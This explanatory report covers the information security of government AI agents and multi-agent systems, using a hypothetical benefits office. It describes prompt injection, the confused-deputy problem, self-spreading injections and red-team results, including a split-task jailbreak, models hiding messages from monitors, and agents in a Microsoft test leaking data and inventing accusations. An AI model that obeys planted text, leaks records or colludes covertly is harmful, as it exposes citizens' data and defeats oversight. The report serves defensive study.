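# Information security risks of government AI systems, and how interaction between autonomous systems adds to them

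## Government AI agents and what information security means for them

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Public bodies are giving agents work that clerks and case officers do, such as reading applications, looking up records, drafting decisions and answering letters. Agents need access to files for this work, and often the power to change them, so an agent that makes an error or is manipulated can compromise information security. Information security means keeping confidential information secret, records correct and services usable. Two or more agents that exchange messages, share data or act on each other's output form a multi-agent system. Its security depends on each agent and on how they interact.

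### How an agent works

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces more text, and ordinary software around it handles everything else. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, call the part that runs the agent's loop the harness. It turns the model's output into an action, such as a database query, and returns the outcome to the model as new text. Further software, the scaffold, gives the model its particular tools and a memory of notes and documents that it can retrieve later. Suppose an agent has to check where a claimant lives. The model produces a search of the population register, the harness runs it, and the search returns two people with the same name. The model then produces a second search with a date of birth added, a step that no programmer wrote in advance.

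An agent's permissions determine what its tools may access. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) defines an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T is its tools, E is the environment in which they run, and P is the privileges the agent holds. The environment is listed separately because an agent often inherits passwords and network connections from the computer it runs on, whether or not the task requires them.

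In *How might AI agents make work visible?*, Downs distinguishes agents from chatbots for the British government's website, GOV.UK, by their ability to act on a person's behalf as well as produce text. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* uses the booking of a meeting to illustrate how much an agent may do on its own. At the lowest level, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the next, it drafts an invitation for approval. Above that, it books the meeting from a general instruction and notifies the user, and at the top level it watches people's calendars and reschedules within set limits. A person can catch a bad suggestion at the lowest level with a moment's checking, but at the top level the software has already moved the meeting by the time anyone can check.

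Governments also automated decisions long before language models, and in New South Wales, Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) counts simple rule-following programs as agents too. Agents built on language models raise different security questions. A rule-based benefit calculator applies a programmer's rules to numbers in fixed fields, and it returns an error if someone types a sentence into the income field. An agent built on a language model accepts the sentence, so it can deal with a handwritten letter explaining a gap in someone's earnings, but a stranger's wording can also affect what it does. Reid and colleagues add less dramatic faults: language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and give different results after small changes of phrasing.

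### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The U.S. Code defines information security as protection against unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, and sets three aims for it.

Confidentiality means preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure, including those that protect personal privacy. It fails if, for example, a housing office reveals a woman's new address to the violent husband she fled. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. The statute extends it to authenticity, so a record must come from the source it appears to come from. If someone swaps the bank account number on a pension record, the pension goes to a stranger, even though the record still exists and may still be secret. Availability means timely and reliable access. If a portal fails during the week when jobseekers must report their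 earnings, some can lose a payment even though nobody stole or altered anything.

The aims of information security can conflict: switching off an agent that behaves oddly protects the records but also stops the service. The word "unauthorized" is also hard to apply to agents, because an agent manipulated into disclosing a file uses valid credentials, and the access log shows a permitted user opening a permitted file.

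### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls it agent hijacking when an attacker plants such text in data that an agent is likely to read. The attacker doesn't need an account or password. In a request for information in the Federal Register (2026), the US government distinguished this kind of risk, which comes from the model itself, from flaws that agents share with all software, such as faulty authentication.

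Prompt injection resembles an older flaw called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs them. Engineers solved that by fixing in advance which part of a query is command and which is content, so that input can't run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix. A model receives one run of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it, the model receives that line and the employer's instruction as the same kind of text.

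Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, measured how well language models keep the two apart. They built 9,160 test items, each with a task, a text to perform it on and an unrelated question. In one item, the model has to classify the tone of a paragraph about a company's product launch, and the paragraph contains a question about what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text. To compute the score, the researchers take the items in which the expected word appears when the question is placed in the instructions, and count the share in which it does not appear when the question is placed in the data. A model that separated the two perfectly would score 1. No model they tested achieved high separation, and rewording the prompts or training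 the models further either helped little or made the models less useful. The failure can also occur without an attacker. In one simulated example, an email program was instructed to summarise messages and ignore any requests in them, but it sent the confirmation requested in a colleague's note about a team-building event.

Those models are old now, and later ones resist crude attempts much better. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that when a plain command was planted in a web page, all but one of the tested models obeyed it in at most 2% of attempts. More importantly, the paper examines why injections succeed. Developers label each stretch of a model's input with a role, such as "user" or "tool output", and the model is supposed to treat tool output as information, never as commands. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on the models' internal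 activity to detect which role a passage registered as. They found that style outweighed the label, so a passage that sounded like a user's request registered as one even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Role confusion therefore gives David C's argument from design a mechanism that researchers can observe.

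This weakness may not be permanent. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a change to the model's architecture that rotates the numerical representation of every data token by 90 degrees, so that data and instructions differ from the first layer onward. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, attacks on them succeeded less often, and they stayed as useful as before. However, the work covers only single exchanges, where it is clear which text is the instruction. In an agent's loop, the output of one step becomes the input of the next, so instructions and data are harder to tell apart.

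### Least privilege and the confused deputy

If some planted text will get through, the damage depends on what the agent can access. The usual safeguard is least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, stated the rule and credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. It is harder to apply to an agent that chooses its steps as it goes than to a program whose steps are known, because the agent's owners do not know exactly what it will need and tend to grant extra access. Agents do use such extra access, as in a small experiment by Goel, where an agent whose task required only reading and writing files used a general command line, a far more powerful tool, in four runs out of ten.

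Excess privilege is most dangerous when someone else can use it. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges induces to act for them. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Unlike the customers, the compiler had permission to write to the company's billing file. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, show that a customer who named the billing file could get the compiler to overwrite it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there.

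The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cyber agencies of five countries wrote jointly, applies the term "confused deputy" to agents. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only lower the risk and limit the damage. David C endorses a rule that emerged from a public exchange between two programmers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from another party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading letters from strangers would then have almost no access. This is a problem for public authorities, because much of their job is to read such letters and act on them.

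### What is particular to government

Unlike a shop, which can close its inbox or turn customers away, a benefits office, court or tax authority generally has to accept filings from anyone entitled to submit them, including people with bad intentions. The law therefore keeps open a channel for prompt injection. These offices also hold data that people had no real choice about giving, such as tax returns and the medical evidence behind disability claims. A taxpayer who distrusts the tax authority's security cannot go elsewhere, as a shop's customer could, and nobody can replace a leaked diagnosis as they would a leaked password.

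Public records also have legal force. An entry in a file can stop a payment, withdraw a licence or open an investigation, and it keeps that effect until someone notices and overturns it. The Government of Canada therefore treats grants, procurement, regulation and decisions affecting rights or finances as high-impact uses. The *Agentic AI addendum* to the Australian government's technical standard for AI gives payments, entitlements and mass notifications as examples of actions a person should approve beforehand.

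Many government systems run on old software. Designers of decades-old registers often assumed that trained staff would use them at office terminals, and an account on such a system may give access to every file or none. An agency that connects an AI agent to one may be unable to restrict the agent to the files it needs, even if the agency wants to follow the principle of least privilege.

Agencies also buy from the same suppliers. Intruders reached several US federal agencies through tampered updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, a breach discovered in 2020. When many agents rely on the same or closely related language models, a condition known as model monoculture, they share weaknesses, and text that misleads one may well mislead the others. This can weaken redundancy, the use of several systems for one task so that one can catch or replace another's failure. A flaw in the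 shared model can make supposedly independent systems fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

Finally, some of the attackers are states. A fraudster wants money quickly, while a foreign intelligence service may want the records themselves and can wait years for them. In 2015, for example, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people. Banks and hospitals share several of these traits, but the combination sets large public agencies apart.

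### A claim in a benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office runs on five agents. Its division of labour resembles the specialised roles in the *Agentic AI addendum*, where one agent routes requests, another finds information and another carries out permitted actions.

| Agent | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Forms, scanned documents and emails from the public | The case file, a summary that it writes for each claim |
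| Records | The case file, the office's claimant records, earnings data from the tax authority | Claimant records, including address and bank account |
| Eligibility | The case file, the claimant's record, the benefit rules | The decision and the amount |
| Payment | The decision, the amount, the bank account | Payment orders |
| Correspondence | The case file, the decision, letters from the claimant | No records, but it sends letters and emails out of the office |

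A warehouse worker who has lost his job applies for help with his rent. He uploads a tenancy agreement, a dismissal letter and a bank statement. The intake agent reads all three and writes a case file, which lists rent of 900 a month, two children, employment that ended in March and a new bank account. It then passes the file to the records agent. This is a handoff, a point where one agent passes work or information to another. The records agent finds the man's record from an earlier claim, replaces the old account number and adds his recent earnings. The eligibility agent applies the rules and enters an award of 420 a month, the payment agent orders the first transfer, and the correspondence agent writes to him with the reasons for the decision.

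In principle, this arrangement applies least privilege fairly well, because the intake agent, which reads whatever strangers send, cannot move money, and the payment agent never reads what they sent. But only the intake agent saw the tenancy agreement. The eligibility agent computes the award from a rent figure in an official file, and nothing about the figure shows whether it came from the agreement, a misreading or a planted line of text. If the intake agent writes 9,000 instead of 900 and every later agent accepts the figure, the result is a cascading failure, in which a fault in one component spreads because others accept its output.

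Confidentiality, integrity and availability are each at risk at a different point in this system. The correspondence agent is the most likely source of a leak because it holds private details, reads outside text and can send messages out. A wrong entry by the records agent damages a file that other decisions will rely on for years. Because each agent waits for the one before it, a stoppage at intake soon delays new payments.

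Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, including insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. When agents did coordinate, one typically passed a query and its full context to a specialist agent, with little back-and-forth.

### Who controls the other agent

So far, all five agents belong to one agency, which sets their permissions, keeps their logs and can switch any of them off. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance. If the records agent queries an agent run by the tax authority instead of a tax database, each body controls only its own side, and the two must rely on agreed rules. Reid and colleagues call this federated governance. Public services are moving towards such links between agencies. In *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, the British government described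 an agent that could update a person's driving licence after a move, register them with a doctor and put them on the right electoral roll. The *Agentic AI addendum* lists several emerging protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another, including the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent.

In the most open setting, government agents meet agents that belong to citizens or companies. The warehouse worker's own assistant might fill in the form, and his landlord's software might answer the office's query about the lease. No common authority governs these agents, and Reid and colleagues start from distrust, with each side verifying what the other sends. An outside agent can attack a government system even if its owner intends no harm. Kovacs (2026) reported in *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites* that agents trying to collect public data appeared to have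 attempted to break into the websites of the US Department of Education and of Library and Archives Canada.

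## Why connecting agents can add risk: the theoretical argument

Staff could secure the five agents in the benefits office one at a time, by testing each, limiting its permissions and logging its actions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) argues that this would miss some threats, which arise only when agents interact. The paper calls the study of these threats multi-agent security and lists eleven of them, including swarms of agents that overwhelm a target and agents that collude in secret. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) covers more than security. It sorts the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and names seven conditions that make these failures more likely, including network effects and poor security between agents.

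Lists of threats show that connecting agents can do harm, but they don't show how much harm, or what baseline to compare it with. For an office like this one, the argument that connection adds risk rests mainly on four mechanisms: connected agents offer more places to attack, they accept each other's output, they combine capabilities that are harmless separately, and they can spread a compromise from one agent to another. Each mechanism can be worked through with simple arithmetic, which also makes its assumptions explicit.

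### More places to attack

If every agent in a group can send messages to every other, a group of n agents has n(n − 1) one-way channels, because each agent has n − 1 possible recipients. Increasing the group from 5 agents to 20 therefore raises the number of channels from 20 to 380, which is nineteen times as many for four times the agents. On each channel, an attacker can forge a message or an agent can misread it.

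The benefits office does not use all 20, because its work runs mostly in a line, and a line of five agents has only four handoffs. But a count of planned handoffs misses some connections. Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can read and write. The case file is such a link, since the intake agent writes it and three other agents read it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a security study of AI trading systems, adds routes that no diagram of message traffic would show. Agents can read the same poisoned source or run on the same flawed model, and people can copy one agent's output to a place where another agent reads it. A clerk who pastes the intake agent's summary into an email to the tax authority connects two agents, and the email does not show that software wrote the summary.

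Connecting agents also gives attackers more kinds of target. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a simple chatbot, where the only path of attack runs from the user's input to the model's output, with a multi-agent system, where attackers can also aim at shared memory, tools and the traffic between components.

More agents give an attacker more targets. If an attacker compromises each of n agents with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none is compromised is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 2%, this is 9.6% for five agents and 33% for twenty.

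This result would be the same for twenty agents in twenty unconnected offices, so it is not an effect of connecting them. It also depends on the assumption that every agent is equally exposed. In the benefits office, however, only the intake and correspondence agents read what the public sends. If each of those has a 2% chance of compromise and an attacker can reach the others only through them, the chance of a first break-in is about 4%.

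The result also depends on what p measures. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to decisions instead of agents. An agent that goes wrong on one file in 10,000 has a 9.5% chance of going wrong at least once in 1,000 files. By that measure, twenty agents that split a pile of letters face about the same exposure as one agent that reads them all. Extra agents add exposure when they bring in new mail, new tools or new links. Attackers can also try repeatedly. A text that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, and an office that has to accept filings cannot easily limit the number of attempts.

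### Inherited trust

Once an attacker controls one agent, the damage depends on what the other agents accept from it. The attacker can gain at most the permissions of the compromised agent, plus those of every agent it can reach, directly or through others, by handoffs where the receiver acts on what it gets without checking it.

The intake agent cannot access bank accounts. But the records agent copies the account number from the case file into the claimant's record, the eligibility agent computes the award from the rent in the same file, and the payment agent sends that award to that account. Whoever controls the intake agent's output can therefore set both the size and the destination of a payment, even though no agent exceeds its permissions. Each later agent acts as a confused deputy, using its own permissions on behalf of the agent before it. An attacker who takes over the payment agent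 can issue payment orders immediately but gains no further powers, because no other agent acts on its output.

*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in a team of agents that responds to cyberattacks. One agent sorts alerts, another gathers logs, another carries out repairs, and an oversight agent enforces approvals. Each agent may be well secured, but the team can still fail if its members blindly trust a message that is misleading or comes from an impostor. Impersonating the oversight agent is especially dangerous because its approval is the last barrier before a drastic repair.

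The agents' combined permissions are an upper limit on what an attacker can do, and a well-designed handoff keeps the attacker well below it. If the payment agent accepts only an amount and an account number, an attacker upstream can choose only those two values. Checks at each handoff reduce the risk further. Three handoffs separate the intake agent from the payment agent. If each lets a false figure through with probability s, independently of the others, the figure reaches the payment agent with probability s³. Three checks that each catch half of the false figures reaching them let 12.5% through, while three that each catch one in ten let 73% through.

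That multiplication is valid only if the checks draw on different evidence. The eligibility agent has only the case file to check a rent of 9,000 against, so the two will match no matter how many times it repeats the check.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

The correspondence agent is a likely source of leaks because it holds private data, reads outside text and sends messages out. Suppose the office splits the job among three agents. A reading agent opens letters from claimants but cannot access files or send mail. A drafting agent can access the files and writes replies but never opens a letter. A mailing agent sends whatever the drafting agent gives it. An auditor who examines the agents one by one will find that none of them has all three abilities.

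Then someone posing as a claimant asks the office in a letter to send the complete file to a new address. The reading agent summarises the letter as a request from the claimant. The drafting agent attaches the file because it is set up to answer claimants, and the mailing agent posts it. The two handoffs have combined private data, text from an outsider and a way to send data out of the office.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Its model consists of capabilities and rules stating which capabilities together produce another. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is A plus everything produced by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. Suppose the only rule is that capabilities u₁ and u₂ together produce a forbidden capability f.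 An agent with only u₁ is safe because cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, and an agent with only u₂ is safe for the same reason. But the two agents together are unsafe because cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

The result depends on rules that require several capabilities at once. If every capability followed from a single other one, two agents together could reach only what one or the other could already reach alone. Spera turns this into a test for groups, using a list of the smallest sets of capabilities that lead to something forbidden. A group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain one of those sets. Compiling the list can be very slow for a large system, but checking a new group against it is quick.

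Spera concedes that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. The theorem shows that separate inspections alone cannot guarantee the safety of a group, but not that any particular connection is dangerous. Its model pools everything the agents can do, while a real handoff may pass on much less. If the reading agent could pass on only one of six request codes, and the mailing agent used only the address on record, this leak would fail even though the group would still have all three abilities. Spera also found joint dependencies in 42.6% of recorded tasks that used several software tools. Those were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows how common such dependencies are but is little evidence of how often they cause harm.

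Under stricter conditions, rules for individual agents can protect the whole system. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for agents that learn by trial and reward. Designers write a contract that gives each agent a duty, then certify that the system is safe if every agent keeps its duty, and that the agents can do so from the starting state onwards. In the benefits office, the records agent might have to mark every new bank account as unconfirmed until the claimant verifies it by post, and the payment agent might have to pay only into confirmed accounts. Stopping a diverted payment requires both duties. Designers derive these duties from what the whole office must never do, whereas an ordinary inspection starts from a single agent. An agency could not count on a language model to keep such a duty, so conventional software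 would have to enforce it.

Attackers can also combine agents on purpose. Jones and colleagues (2024), in an experiment described by Hammond and colleagues, paired a highly capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model stripped of its safeguards. They split the task of writing vulnerable code, giving the capable model the difficult pieces that looked innocent and the weaker model the pieces that looked suspicious. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the pair succeeded 43%.

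Information combines in a similar way. For example, a benefits agent might confirm which district office handles a woman's claim, a school transport agent her children's bus route, and a health agent the name of her clinic. None of them has disclosed her address, but a violent husband who collects all three answers may be able to find her. Hammond and colleagues call this an inference attack, and it could not be detected from any single agent's log.

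### How a compromise spreads

A compromise can spread if the text that takes over one agent also makes that agent send the text to others. Researchers describe this with arithmetic from epidemiology. Let k be the number of agents a compromised agent reaches, and let q be the chance that each of them obeys the text and passes it on. Each compromise then causes R = kq new ones on average. In a large network, the spread tends to die out when R is below 1 and can keep growing when R is above 1.

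If k = 4 and q = 0.2, then R = 0.8. The first compromise causes 0.8 more on average, those cause 0.64, and those in turn cause 0.51. The total averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 compromised agents, including the first. If k = 8 and q is still 0.2, then R = 1.6. Successive rounds then average 1.6, 2.6, 4.1 and 6.6 new compromises, and they keep growing as long as uncompromised agents remain.

Even when R exceeds 1, the spread can die out by chance. There is a 17% chance (0.8⁸) that all eight contacts resist, and the spread can also die out later. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gives the total probability of dying out, x, as the smallest solution of x = (1 − q + qx)ᵏ. For k = 8 and q = 0.2, x is about 0.30, so roughly 70% of first compromises would start a self-sustaining outbreak. The threshold depends only on the product kq, so an agency that halves q by buying a more resistant model, then doubles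 k by letting each agent write to twice as many others, is no further below the threshold than before.

Wu and colleagues calculate the number of contacts by multiplying the rate at which a compromised agent passes on work by how long it stays compromised. An agent that passes on eight files a day, each to a different agent, reaches eight others if staff need a day to stop it and four if they need half a day. Halving the response time, with no other change, lowers R from 1.6 to 0.8 in the example. In their account, the spread can also start without an attacker. An agent may stumble on a prohibited shortcut during legitimate work, and agents that would rarely invent the shortcut may adopt it when they receive work that already uses it.

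All this assumes a network so large that uncompromised agents never run out, but in the benefits office they run out almost immediately. If each of the five agents could reach the other four, with one attempt per pair and q = 0.2, a first compromise would end with about 2.3 compromised agents on average, instead of the 5 expected in a very large network. All five would be compromised about 8% of the time. The threshold means little for an office of this size, but it would matter for a government-wide network in which hundreds of agents exchanged messages or read a common noticeboard.

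The formula also assumes that agents are alike, but a few may do most of the spreading. In the experiments of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 53% of infected agents infected no others. Suppose one agent in ten reaches 80 others and the rest reach none. The average is still 8 contacts and R is still 1.6, but nine out of ten randomly placed compromises would not spread, while the tenth would infect about 16 agents in its first round. An agency with such a network would do better to protect the few well-connected agents than to lower the average number of contacts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that real groups of agents share back-end systems and credentials, that defenders adapt, and that links change over time, all of which violate the threshold's assumptions.

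Harm can spread through agents that have not been compromised. In a market, one manipulated agent can push a price down, and other agents then sell for sound reasons. In the benefits office, the eligibility agent likewise does its job correctly but works from the inflated rent figure. As *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out, isolating compromised agents would not stop this, because the agents that pass the harm on are working correctly. An agent also normally has good reason to accept an official record, so the chance that the next agent accepts the error may be close to 1, far above any rate at which agents obey planted text.

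### When the agents share a model

The figure of 9.6% for five agents assumed that each one is compromised independently of the others. That assumption is probably wrong for agents that run on the same language model, because they share its weaknesses. The effect of shared weaknesses is visible when each agent's risk stays at 2% and only the shared part of that risk changes.

| Source of each agent's 2% risk | At least one of five compromised | All five compromised |
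|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate causes | 9.6% | About 3 in a billion |
| Half from a flaw that takes all five at once | 5.9% | 1% |
| Entirely from a flaw that takes all five at once | 2% | 2% |

A shared model therefore makes it less likely that at least one agent is compromised, but far more likely that all of them are compromised together. This correlation helps the defenders if an attacker needs only one agent to leak a file. But if a fraudulent payment requires several agents to fail together, the correlation removes most of the protection that having several agents seemed to provide.

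Availability follows the same pattern. If five agents work in sequence and each is up 99% of the time, the whole line runs about 95% of the time when their outages are independent. If all five depend on one supplier and always go down together, the line runs 99% of the time, but no part of the office can process a claim during an outage.

Correlation also makes an average q misleading. A value of 0.2 might mean that every planted text has a one-in-five chance of working on each agent it reaches, or that one text in five works on every agent and the rest work on none. With k = 4, the average R is 0.8 in both cases, but in the second case a fifth of the texts have an R of 4. An attacker who can test texts beforehand on the same commercial model will send one of those.

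### The argument that division reduces risk

So far this section has compared connected agents with the same agents kept apart. A benefits office can rarely keep its agents apart, because somebody has to read the letter, look up the record and order the payment. The realistic alternative to five connected agents may be a single agent that does everything, and dividing the work among several agents can be safer than that.

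A single agent would read strangers' letters while also holding the claimant records and the power to pay. If it followed an instruction planted in a letter, the attacker could use all of that access at once. Everything the agent reads can influence everything it does, so it is in effect more tightly connected than any group of agents. Splitting the work among several agents removes paths of influence, and ordinary software can check what passes from the agent that reads letters to the agent that pays, rejecting anything other than, say, a number within a set range. On this view, risk depends on what each agent may do and what may pass between them, not on how many agents there are. Large organisations have long divided duties this way. Reid and colleagues cite the rule that no one person may both initiate and approve a consequential action, and they expect it to carry over to agents.

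There is evidence that dividing a system between agents can make it safer. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) took 649 prompt injections that had all succeeded against a single agent and replayed them against divided versions. Splitting the tools between agents cut the success rate to 0.31%. Keeping the single agent's broad access but forcing messages into a fixed format cut it to 14.18%, and combining the split with the fixed format stopped every attack. The drop is large, but the test used only attacks chosen because they beat the single agent, and attacks written to pass from one agent to the next might succeed more often. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) notes that separation is also the core of several other defences. Even Hammond and colleagues, who write about the dangers of multi-agent systems, allow that such systems could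 be more robust than single agents.

A simple calculation combines the two arguments. Suppose a single all-purpose agent has a 2% chance of a compromise that leads to a fraudulent payment. Now split the work between a reading agent, which has the same 2% chance of being compromised, and a payment agent, and let r be the chance that a compromise of the reader spreads to the payment agent. If r is 10%, the risk of a fraudulent payment falls to 0.2%. If the payment agent does whatever the reader tells it, r is 100% and the risk stays at 2%. With five readers, each separately exposed to a 2% risk, the total risk at r = 10% is about 1%, half that of the single agent. With twenty readers it is 3.9%, nearly double. When the risks are small, dividing the work reduces the total risk as long as the number of separately exposed readers multiplied by r is below 1.

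Splitting an agent into several therefore helps most when an agency starts with one powerful agent and can limit what the parts pass to each other to a few checked values. If the parts can write freely to one another through a shared file, most of the attack paths that the split removed return. Connecting agents is most dangerous when they already have broad powers and begin to exchange free text, as could happen if the benefits office linked its records agent to an agent at the tax authority.

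A narrow handoff can also hide mistakes. Passing on the original material in full, as in the commercial systems that Reid and colleagues examined, leaves little room for misunderstanding. If the eligibility agent received the tenancy agreement along with the rent figure, it could notice that 9,000 should have been 900, but it would also read any line that someone had planted in the agreement. Sending only the figure would keep out the planted text but hide the mistake. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a design in which an exploring agent passes only short hints to the agent that acts, and the size of the hints can be adjusted to balance security and usefulness.

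Separation of duties also assumes that the parties do not collude. Requiring a second signature works with human staff because two people seldom share a motive for fraud, and they risk their jobs if they commit it. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models hid messages in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. In these experiments, larger models were better at hiding messages. Nothing suggests that five agents processing rent claims would start doing this unprompted. The possibility is more serious where a government agent deals with outside agents whose owners would profit from collusion.

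### What the formulas need

The 2%, the 10% and the 0.2 in these examples are invented, and small changes to them can change the conclusions. With eight contacts per agent, the threshold for spread is q = 12.5%. An office that measured q as 10%, give or take five percentage points, could not tell whether it was above or below the threshold.

Published attack rates only partly fill the gap. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* uses the success rates of prompt injections against current models but treats them as upper limits, because an agent that obeys a planted text does not necessarily pass it on. Wu and colleagues conclude that R has to be estimated in the deployment itself. Testing a single handoff does not show how many other agents a compromised agent would contact or how soon somebody would stop it. The crossing rate r also has to be estimated in the deployment, with attacks designed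 for the particular handoff. So does the correlation between agents, which cannot be measured by testing one agent. Even good measurements will become outdated as attackers rewrite their texts and suppliers replace their models.

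## Experiments on attacks and errors that pass between agents

To measure how much connections between agents add to the risk, researchers first need to know what an attacker can do to a single agent. CAISI, a US government body, helped to establish this baseline in July 2025 when it tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team found two conventional software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The team bypassed those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, and this attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one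 business day.

The 50% figure is the success rate of a single elaborate attack, built by specialists who had early access to the product, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary planted text succeeds.

### How often attacks on one agent succeed

Public competitions have tested many more attacks. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, collected 1.8 million prompt injections against agents running on 22 models. More than 60,000 of them, about one in thirty, made an agent violate its policies. A later competition, described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, drew over 250,000 attempts from more than 400 people against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but attacks that beat weaker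 models were not particularly likely to work on the more resistant ones. An attacker who finds a text that beats an office's most resistant model therefore has a good chance against its less resistant models too.

Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. The security firm Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5, an older model from Anthropic, and The Decoder reported the results in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate for strong attacks was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Presumably some attacks or tasks hardly ever work against a given model, however often someone tries.

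Newer models resist prompt injection far better. The Decoder reported in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases on a general Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. They never succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a different test, so the two sets don't form a single trend. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's documentation for two later models, reports that resistance improved again, but that Mythos 5.1 was relatively prone to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify. An agent receives this kind of claim when another agent tells it that a supervisor has approved a request.

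### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

The first experiments on self-spreading instructions date from 2024. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* introduced planted text that copies itself from one agent to the next. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated agents that chatted in rounds and kept albums of images. Attacking the agents one at a time would have reached 32 of 256 in 32 rounds. An image with specially altered pixels spread exponentially and reached all of them, while ordinary planted instructions infected none. In a simulation of a million agents, the image was placed in the albums of one in every 1,024, and almost all the agents were infected before round 32. A share of one in 1,024 needs only ten doublings to cover everyone, which makes this speed less surprising. The attack required a way to put the image directly into the agents' albums.

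*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studied a more realistic attacker, who can only plant content on the internet or in a file that the victim's agents later open. The attack redirects the whole system by targeting the messages that agents use to coordinate, such as reports on the state of a task. It succeeded against models and software on which earlier attacks had failed. A system that resisted planted text at the point of entry could therefore still be compromised once another agent had relayed that text.

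Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal Microsoft platform where more than 100 agents posted in forums, exchanged messages and traded goods on behalf of people. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5. In one test, the attacker sent a single message that asked for private data and told the recipient to forward the message. All six agents in the test group disclosed data and forwarded it. The message then returned to the first agent and circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their activity limits. By then it had used over 100 language model calls, all billed to the victims. The message therefore damaged both confidentiality and availability.

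In another of these tests, which concerned integrity, the attacker induced one agent to post a false accusation against another, then nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented corroborating details. In a third test, three fake auditors vouched for one another whenever an agent tried to check their story. Many agents complied, and one handed over a list of its contacts with summaries of their conversations. That agent had sought a second source, as a cautious clerk would, but the attacker controlled every source it consulted.

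Microsoft Research presents these as case studies. The whole chain of six agents came from one message, and there was no comparison group of agents working under narrower rules, so six out of six is not a success rate. A small fraction of agents adopted security habits that limited how far attacks spread.

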